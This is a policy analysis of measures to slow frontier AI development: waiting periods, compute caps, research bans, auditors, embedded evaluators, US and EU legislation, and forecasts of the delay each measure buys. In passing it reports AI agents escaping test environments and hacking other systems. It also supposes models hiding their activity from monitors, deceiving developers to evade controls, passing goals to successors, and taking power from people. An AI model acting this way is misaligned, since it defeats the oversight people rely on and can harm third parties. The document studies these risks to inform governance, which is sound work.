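Some writers want companies to release a model to the public before using it for AI research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes letting a model help build its successor only after the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Without such a rule, he expects companies to keep their best models to themselves, because release takes a lot of work that does not speed up their research. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes a similar rule without the 90-day wait, and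 concedes that it would not slow AI enough on its own. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release while a company continues to develop and use its models internally.

Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is certainly too dangerous to use in building its successor. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he doubts they would catch it tampering with the next model's training. The argument is persuasive where both dangers depend on the same monitoring, but less so where the danger comes from the user, since a company can vet its employees and cannot vet millions of customers.

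Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, so under Patel's rule its researchers could not use those models to build new ones. Public release would give foreign developers more capable models to distil. Patel suggests that released models could refuse to do advanced AI research, which would keep rivals from using them as researchers but not from training on their other answers.

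### Scientific freedom and enforcement

A ban on research restricts what people may investigate, and the surveillance needed to enforce it could be turned against dissidents or legitimate scientists. Scher acknowledges both dangers. Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think it necessary here and would keep the ban as narrow as possible. In reply to fears of authoritarianism, they argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive soon, or that it would give its owners such power, will find this reply unconvincing and see mainly the ban's drawbacks.

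Waiting periods are much easier to reconcile with scientific freedom because researchers can still study and publish whatever they like. They lose only the use of one tool for a limited time. Parekh notes that Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so universities and most businesses would be unaffected.

Critics can also object that a ban would be unenforceable, since nobody can find every group with eight chips. Scher replies that a ban does not have to stop everyone. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors would avoid illegal research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Rewards for whistleblowers could expose more violations. An American programme for reporting securities fraud gives them 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid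 out more than $2 billion since 2010.

This reply is strongest while research depends on scarce human experts, who can be deterred or can report their employers. Once a model can do the research itself, a secret project needs only the model's weights and enough chips. A government that wants to keep the option of a research ban would therefore have to secure the weights of such models before they spread.

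A waiting period has fewer targets, all large companies with records that auditors can inspect. It is difficult to enforce inside those companies because an employee could describe a capabilities project as safety work, and a model could disguise its activity from the software that monitors it. Embedded evaluators could compare a sample of transcripts with the changes researchers make to the next model, and ask where each important idea came from.

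## Rules, auditors and regulators

Compute caps, waiting periods and research bans all require someone who can inspect an AI company and someone, often a different body, who can make it stop. An auditor can tell outsiders that a model is dangerous, but others must decide what to do about it, while a licensing agency can keep the model off the market. The table sorts the main instruments by whether they can delay development themselves. A safety framework, in the second row, is a company's written explanation of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

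| Instrument | Can it delay development? | Example in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Yes, for as long as the company keeps it | Anthropic's 14-day waiting period |
| Published safety framework | Only if it says when the company must stop and someone can enforce it | California's SB 53, in force |
| Incident reporting | No, but it warns people who could | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
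| Independent audit | Only if a bad result has consequences | Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | No, but they can warn earlier than auditors | METR staff at Anthropic |
| Liability for harm | Indirectly, by making haste expensive | SAFE AI Act, a draft |
| Licensing | Yes, until the regulator approves | MONITOR Act, a bill |
| Power to block a model | Yes, if the regulator uses it | European Commission, since August 2026 |

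### Laws in force or about to start

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that rely mainly on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises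 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits don't begin until 2028.

Reporting deadlines affect whether a regulator can act before a company moves on. Suppose Anthropic finds dangerous behaviour on the first day of its 14-day waiting period. Under California's deadline, the company could start using the model to build the next one before it had to report the problem to the state. It would have to report to New York with about eleven days of the waiting period left, but the state could act in that time only if it also had the power to intervene.

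The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, but also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. A federal draft from June 2026 dropped the harm requirement but left out deception. For a policy of buying time, the best definition includes both deception and escapes that cause no harm, because these are the warnings that come early enough to be useful.

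The requirement that companies publish safety frameworks has spread further than any other rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on it among American states and other governments. Governments agree on it easily, partly because each company can write its own framework. But a framework that promises only to "consider" further safeguards when a model becomes dangerous will not delay anything.

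The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had gotten out of test environments and hacked other systems.

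Losing the European market would cost a developer revenue, but it could still train the model elsewhere and use it for its own research. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped, as The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission can do little about a model until its developer brings it to market, and by then the model may already have helped build its successor.

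### Informal control in Washington

The US government has no comparable statute but has gained considerable influence without one. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to certain frontier models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* argues that this amounts to mandatory licensing, because no company with a relevant model would be wise to refuse. It also argues that 90 days would be too long for such a scheme, since a whole product cycle is shorter.

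In August, the White House met the leading developers and agreed a voluntary framework with them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government kept the rules private and that smaller developers complained. By December, developers in effect needed approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They add that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

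The government can start informal licensing quickly because it does not have to wait for Congress. But developers cannot prepare for a standard they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it equally. Officials can also relax the standard without telling anyone. A check before public release also does not govern what a company does with the model internally.

### Three bills in Congress

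By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
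|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What developers face | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before each advanced model's release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |
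| Who can stop what | The government can block dangerous models | The regulator can withhold approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt; officials can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of AI progress. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to keep within limits on the growth of capabilities "or on inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Since compute is an input, CAISI could presumably cap research compute under the same clause without a new vote in Congress.

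These powers would arrive late, because most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. If time horizons doubled every seven months, they would be about six times as long by then as at passage, and if they doubled twice as fast, about 35 times as long. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as "targeted" and reserves it for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, so it would be hard to use for a precautionary slowdown.

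FRONTIER has changed the most. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, seven weeks after publishing a longer discussion draft, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* considers very fast for Congress. The July version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write rules on company frameworks and on licensing the verifiers, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Only the SAFE AI Act has a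 Republican sponsor, Maloy.

A drafter who wants to buy time should look closely at what happens if the regulator does nothing. A slow or understaffed agency delays every release under a licensing law such as MONITOR, but none if it only has the power to block, because developers may go ahead until it stops them. A blueprint for federal rules published on OpenAI's website falls in between: CAISI evaluates models but cannot block them, and developers can release them once a deadline passes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a check is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models.

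The level of danger that justifies a block also matters. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A regulator could use this power against a model that was about to help someone release a pathogen, but would struggle to use it against one that might be subtly sabotaging AI research, since nobody could show that deaths were imminent.

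### Liability

A company that must pay for the damage its models do has a reason to test them longer. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, including breaking into another company's systems. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would have created a duty of care for AI companies and overridden state AI laws.

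Liability does not require a regulator to predict which model is dangerous, and it keeps working as the technology changes. But courts act after harm has occurred, and no company can pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the dangers that most worry supporters of a slowdown. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harms would give the other duties in OpenAI's blueprint their force, but complains that the blueprint states the principle without turning it into a workable standard.

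### Who does the checking

Auditors who depend on the companies they audit may judge them too leniently. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. That forbids paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator who writes a harsh report may still lose next year's contract. A regulator could avoid this by charging all developers a fee and assigning the evaluators itself.

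The Foundation for American Innovation supports FRONTIER's licensed private verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might be able to test their models faster and more independently than a new private testing industry could. The small number of developers is a good reason to start with a government team, provided it can hire people who understand the models. If the rules later cover dozens of developers, it will be harder to do without private verifiers.

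Embedded evaluators see much more than ordinary auditors. On October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

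An evaluator with an agreed scope may come across a worrying experiment and have no right to investigate it. A delay in publication may last longer than the model's waiting period, in which case the public would learn of a problem only after the company had deployed the model. Redactions are easier to defend because a company has trade secrets and security measures to protect, but evaluators should at least be able to say when they disagree with one.

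The AI Futures Project sets out several levels of access an auditor might have, from lowest to highest: public information, answers to a list of questions, a laptop with an employee's access to company systems, and a desk inside the company. An auditor could also measure compute use directly, for example with devices that monitor the data centre's network. Auditors who only read documents and attend meetings may be able to judge a company's safety practices, but will find it harder to confirm that no undeclared training run is under way.

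None of these evaluators can stop anything, and they have access only because the companies allow it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff wants the law to require independent monitors at every frontier company, and he welcomes the companies' own interest in the idea. A legal requirement would also let Congress set the scope of the monitoring and the rules on publication. Congress could require evaluators to report serious findings to the regulator immediately, even while they and the company argued over what to publish.

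### Limiting risk directly

If outsiders can judge how dangerous a company's work is, a regulator could limit the danger itself instead of compute or the pace of research. Under the version the AI Futures Project proposes, it would work like this:

1. The government appoints several outside assessors and gives them employee-level access to each frontier company.
2. The company presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its plans for the coming period are safe enough.
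3. Each assessor estimates the chance that those plans lead to a catastrophe, such as AI systems permanently taking power from people.
4. The regulator takes a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company.
5. If the average exceeds the limit, the company has to change its plans.

The group illustrates the limit with invented figures. In its example, AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. Racing through that period would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this works out to roughly 1% per company per month.

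The resulting limit is very high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times that rate, and the accident would be far worse. A constant monthly limit also permits more total risk the longer a slowdown lasts. If each of three companies runs an independent risk of 1% a month, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 42% after 18 months and 66% after three years. Legislators would need to limit the total as well, or lower the monthly figure over time.

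A limit on risk has advantages over a limit on FLOP. Two companies may train models with the same compute while only one of them monitors its AI agents or has a plan for a model that turns out more capable than expected. A compute threshold treats these companies the same, even though assessors would judge their risks differently. Suppose a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. A compute cap would slow the company down, whereas a limit on risk would push it to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem. Companies would also have a commercial reason to reduce risk, since a safer company could move faster.

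All of this depends on the assessors' judgment. Suppose three of them put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%. With equal weights the average is 1.33%, and the company fails. If the regulator reduces the pessimist's weight from a third to a fifth, the average is exactly 1%, and the company passes. Experience will not settle who was right. A company with a true risk of 1% a month has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and after such a year an assessor who had said 0.1% would seem as accurate as one who had said 1%.

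The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and that a biased judgment is much harder to prove than a false compute report. The method also needs numbers that evaluators do not yet produce, since METR's published report on the risk inside AI companies contains no quantitative estimates. A monthly limit would also give companies little reason to do research whose benefits come years later. For now, assessments are better suited to tightening a compute limit than to replacing it. A company that failed an assessment could lose part of its research allowance, but no company could exceed the basic cap by persuading assessors that its models are safe.

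### Regulating companies or models

Audits, embedded evaluators and limits on risk all apply to a company's work as a whole, which fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of individual models. Lawmakers have partly adopted this approach. New York's law applies to companies above a certain revenue, and the July version of FRONTIER sorted developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

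The case for regulating companies rather than individual models is strongest when the danger arises before release. A company that automates its own research may be using dozens of models at once, many of them unreleased or only partly trained. A rule that applies to the company covers all of them, along with its security and its procedures for shutting a model down, and lawyers do not have to decide what counts as a separate model.

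A revenue test would miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing. A spending test closes that gap but requires a careful definition of AI development. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the U.S. House of Representatives, includes one. Drafters also have to add up spending across subsidiaries, or companies will split themselves up to stay below the threshold.

Neither test catches a small developer that reproduces a dangerous capability cheaply. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. If training methods became 3.5 times as efficient each year and the price of compute stayed the same, another company could match those runs two years later for about $41 million. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it could do so for $5 million. Either sum is far below any sensible spending threshold. Regulating companies therefore works well to slow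 the leaders, who reach each new level of capability first, but a government that fears the spread of an existing capability still has to test individual models.

### The record of voluntary commitments

Companies can act long before a legislature does. Amodei argues that their example spreads through a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts good staff because of it, and so pushes its rivals to follow. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

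Embedded evaluators seem to fit this account. Anthropic committed to them in September and had them in place by October, and OpenAI announced its own in November. But Amodei mentions that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence was also pushing the industry in this direction, so competition for staff may have had little influence.

Pausing is a harder test, and the record on it is worse. Anthropic had committed to pause on its own, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped those commitments in February 2026. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited this decision as a reason, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

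Anthropic has since adopted its 14-day waiting period and postponed a training run by at least six weeks, so it still accepts some delay voluntarily. But these steps delayed it by weeks, whereas pausing alone could have lost it the lead. Companies are least likely to keep a voluntary promise when doing so would let a competitor get ahead, which is also when a slowdown most depends on it. A government can reasonably use voluntary measures to try out evaluators and waiting periods, but should not rely on them for a long delay.

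A coalition of advocacy groups drew a similar conclusion in a September letter to Senate leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the other signers wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and the freedom for states to go further.

### Regulatory capture

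David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", as Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The unpublished federal framework gives the charge some support, since the leading companies attended the meeting that produced it and smaller ones complained about not being kept informed.

It fits most of the proposed legislation less well, because revenue thresholds exempt small developers, and speed limits, like SB 27's cap, mainly restrain the leaders. The chief executives of other large companies backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but their support is weak evidence either way, because they may share his fears or may all prefer a market in which nobody can overtake them. The advocacy groups that signed the September letter want stricter rules than the companies have proposed, so the demand for regulation does not come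 only from the industry.

Companies can also capture a law by making it weak. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft puts its business interests first and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the bill contained sensible policies it had been advocating openly since June. A month later, Amodei's outline added embedded evaluators and speed limits to the company's proposals, which answers part of the criticism. But publishing an outline is easier than turning it into law, and a better test will be whether Anthropic's lobbyists support a bill that lets the government stop one of the company's models before disaster is imminent.

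## Estimating how much delay a measure buys

A regulator can enforce a cap or a waiting period perfectly and still gain only a few weeks. To estimate the gain, an analyst picks a milestone, such as AI that can replace a company's human researchers, forecasts when developers will reach it with and without the measure, and takes the difference between the two dates. No government has yet capped research compute, and Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period only on November 30, 2026, so the published estimates of delay all come from models. These models draw on observations, mainly of how AI's capabilities have grown with compute.

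### Slower growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues built one of the simplest models. Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and A is the algorithmic multiplier. The model makes two assumptions:

- Y = F(A × C)
- growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^b

In the first line, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second line, λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up the search for better methods, and b (β in the paper) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

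If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times the growth rate of E. If A grew any faster, ideas would get harder more quickly than the extra experiments could make up for. Suppose also that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute. Then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth rate of research compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ is constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are growth rates on a logarithmic scale, so half of fourfold a year is twofold a year.

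Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If it is, log horizon should rise linearly with log compute, with the same slope in both families. They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The lines flatten somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%.

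The paper does not treat the result as decisive, because it covers only two families. The test also examines only the link between training compute and the time horizon. A limit on research compute depends just as much on the link between experiments and new methods, and the test provides no evidence about that link.

We can convert this result to months using METR's figures for November 2026. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes log2(167/27) = 2.6 more doublings, or about 9.5 months. If a law halved the growth rate of research compute, each doubling would take 7.2 months and the milestone would be about 19 months away, a delay of about 9.5 months. The delay grows with the distance to the milestone, so for 2,000 hours, about a working year, it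 would be 22 months.

These figures are probably too high because the model leaves out labour, which an appendix to the paper adds. If labour has two-thirds of the weight in producing new methods, and each year a company's research staff grows 1.6-fold, its compute grows fourfold and methods improve 3.5-fold, then halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon to 60% of its former rate. The 167-hour milestone moves to about 16 months away, a delay of about six months. The delay would be smaller still if AI systems made the supply of labour grow faster than the staff.

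The recent trend suggests that AI systems might be speeding up AI research. The length of tasks they can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and now doubles every 3.6 months, almost twice as fast. If compute alone set the pace, its growth rate should have almost doubled too. If AI labour explains part of the change, a limit on compute would slow only the rest. METR's move to harder tasks complicates the comparison between the two rates.

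Whitfill and colleagues modeled what would happen if OpenAI's compute followed the company's own forecasts, under which growth slows after about 2028. Models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, a stricter standard than the usual 50%, the delay would be seven years. Milestones reached before 2028 would hardly move. The 2029 and 2033 dates are now outdated, since METR's November trend reaches a one-month horizon in the second half of 2027.

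### A sudden cut in compute

The model above describes steady growth in research compute, but a low cap would cut that compute abruptly. Forecasters who use the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, have derived a formula for such a cut.

The forecasters had to change the usual definition of effective compute, A × C. Dividing C by ten after a tenfold cut overstates the delay, because it treats the company's best model as instantly worse, although the company still has it. Leaving C unchanged understates the delay, because every new method then raises the value of all past training, including runs that ended years before the method was invented. They instead value each operation by the methods in use when the company performs it.

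Let Q be the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model, and T the number of operations the company uses for training each month. R is research effort, which combines experiments and labour. The cut divides T by k and R by n.

1. The company adds A × T to Q each month, so Q grows at the rate g = A × T / Q.
2. Methods improve at the rate R / A^b, as in the earlier model.
3. After the cut, T stays constant, so A × T grows only as fast as A does. If Q grows more slowly than that, g rises, and if Q grows faster, g falls. In the long run Q and A grow at the same rate.
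4. Compare the company with an identical one that had no cut, at the point where each reaches the same Q. Let N be the ratio of their growth rates. Since g = A × T / Q, the company with fewer chips must have methods that are k/N times as efficient.
5. By step 2, the ratio of the growth rates is also n × (k/N)^b. Setting this equal to N and solving gives

N = (n × k^b)^(1/(1+b))

The slowdown factor, N, is how many times as long the company takes to get from one level of capability to another. For a tenfold cut in chips, k is 10. Interviews with AI researchers and surveys suggest that ten times the experimental compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, so n is about 2.5. If b is 1, N = (2.5 × 10)^(1/2) = 5. At any given level of capability, the company's methods are then twice as efficient as those of an otherwise identical company whose chips were not cut, because it has had to make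 up for having fewer chips.

The formula gives sensible answers at its extremes. If ideas never get harder to find (b = 0), better methods eventually make up for the lost training compute, and only the loss of research effort matters, so N = n. If ideas get harder to find extremely fast, better methods cannot make up for any of the lost compute, so N = k. The table shows the slowdown from a tenfold cut for several values of b in between.

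| How fast ideas get harder (b) | Research effort falls 2.5-fold | Research effort falls fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

Simulations with the AI Futures Model give a median slowdown factor of about 6 for a tenfold cut in chips, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding, the median is about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving now. The estimate of n is also weak, because it relies on researchers' opinions rather than an experiment in which a company works with a tenth of its chips. The real slowdown may be somewhat larger than the formula predicts, since some improvements require training a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with fewer chips.

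Both companies in the comparison have a fixed amount of compute, one at the full level and one at a tenth of it, so N does not include the delay caused by stopping compute growth. In an earlier run of the AI Futures Model, with settings that put fully automated coding in 2030, stopping growth at the start of 2027 delayed that milestone to 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delayed it by only about a year, because the company already had most of the compute it needed.

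A cap on the share of compute used for research works differently, because research compute still grows with the company's total. For Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, a cut from 64% to 15% sets research compute back by ln(64/15) / ln 4, or 1.05 years, if the total grows fourfold a year. If compute alone drives progress, each later milestone arrives at most about a year late, however far away it is. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, like worldwide sales of AI chips, the maximum delay would be 19 months.

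N is the better guide for a burst of progress that lasts only months, because growth in compute matters less over so short a time. The 15% cap cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If n rises with k as in the researchers' estimate and b is 1, N is about 2.8, so six months of progress would take nearly 17 months.

Cheating or poor accounting would reduce the gain. Larsen and Dean argue that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6% even when companies try hard to evade it. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 15% may be using 21%. N would then fall to about 2.2, and the six months would stretch to 13 months.

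### Estimates for the proposals of 2026

Members of the AI Futures Project, or people using its model, produced all the estimates in the table.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | Self-accelerating AI research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
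| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
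| Postponing one large training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| SB 27's cap and waiting period together | Not specified | "quite optimistically, a year or so" | Lifland and colleagues |

The estimates for waiting periods agree closely, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they come from the same model and would share its errors. They also assume that companies comply fully. Lifland assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, and he calls these assumptions generous. The figure for SB 27 is a judgment, since the bill leaves both of its key numbers blank.

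A waiting period adds little delay because research continues with the slightly older model already in use. In an invented example, a company builds four models in a row, each taking six months of work at today's speed. Each new model doubles the speed of research once the company may use it. The table gives the months needed for each model, with no wait and with a two-month wait.

| Model | No wait | Two-month wait |
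|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Total | 11.25 | 14 |

The company works on the second model for two months at the old speed, then finishes the remaining four months' worth of work in two months at double speed. By the fourth model, research is so fast that the company finishes that model before the wait for the third ends. The three waits add up to six months, but the total delay is only 2.75 months. This is still longer than a single wait, because each late model also delays the next one.

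The published figures follow the same pattern. A 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, or 2.6 times its length. That is less than half of the 84 days that Häggström obtained by adding up six waits. The 60-day wait gains 2.1 times its length, so longer waits gain more in total but less per day of waiting. If the ratio stayed at 2.1, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two that he hopes to use for safety research.

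Postponing a training run gains even less time, because researchers can keep using their existing models and improving their methods. Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's postponement of its next large run therefore probably matters less than its 14-day rule would if the company followed the rule for years.

If a company must spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research, the resulting delay depends on where that compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, AI reaches each level of capability on the same date as it would without the minimum. If it comes from capability research, AI reaches each level later, which gives safety researchers more time but leaves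 the world exposed to each level of risk for longer.

Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. If he is right, a government could get most of the safety benefit without delaying AI. But the result depends on how fast extra compute turns into useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. It also counts only the catastrophes that safety research can prevent, so it is little help in judging a slowdown meant to give more time to legislators or people defending computer systems.

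### Uncertain starting dates

A forecast of when AI would reach a milestone without the measure can be off by more than the delay the measure buys. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. By December his median was May 2027. His colleagues also moved their forecasts earlier, and in November Lifland and colleagues all expected this milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

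Changing one assumption in a forecast can also move its date by more than any delay in the table of proposals. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of judgment that researchers need. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a larger scale, which AI can practise because the answer is easy to check. The other is choosing measurements that reflect real usefulness, which is much harder to check. In the adapted model, AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything by June 2027 if it improves at both equally fast. If it improves at the second a sixth as fast, the date is February 2029, 20 months later.

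A forecaster who is wrong about the date may still be roughly right about the delay, because the same error affects the forecasts with and without the measure. The 15% cap sets research compute back by about a year whether the milestone is two years away or five. The effect of a waiting period depends more on the forecast, because it causes a longer delay when models improve quickly. An official comparing measures should therefore ask for the delay under both a fast and a slow forecast, since a single median leaves out much of what the official needs to know when the two differ a lot.

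### Whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated research

The estimates depend most on what happens when AI systems do nearly all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the bottleneck, which rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without extra hardware. The AI Futures Model allows such an explosion but includes a weaker bottleneck. AI labour for writing code can by itself raise a company's research effort at most 15-fold, however much of it the company has.

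Tom Davidson makes the case against a strong bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts with an equation that economists use for labour and machinery, adapted to AI research:

pace = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 0, enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. If ρ is negative and K is fixed at 1, even unlimited labour cannot raise the pace of progress above 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. Economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts this limit at roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace.

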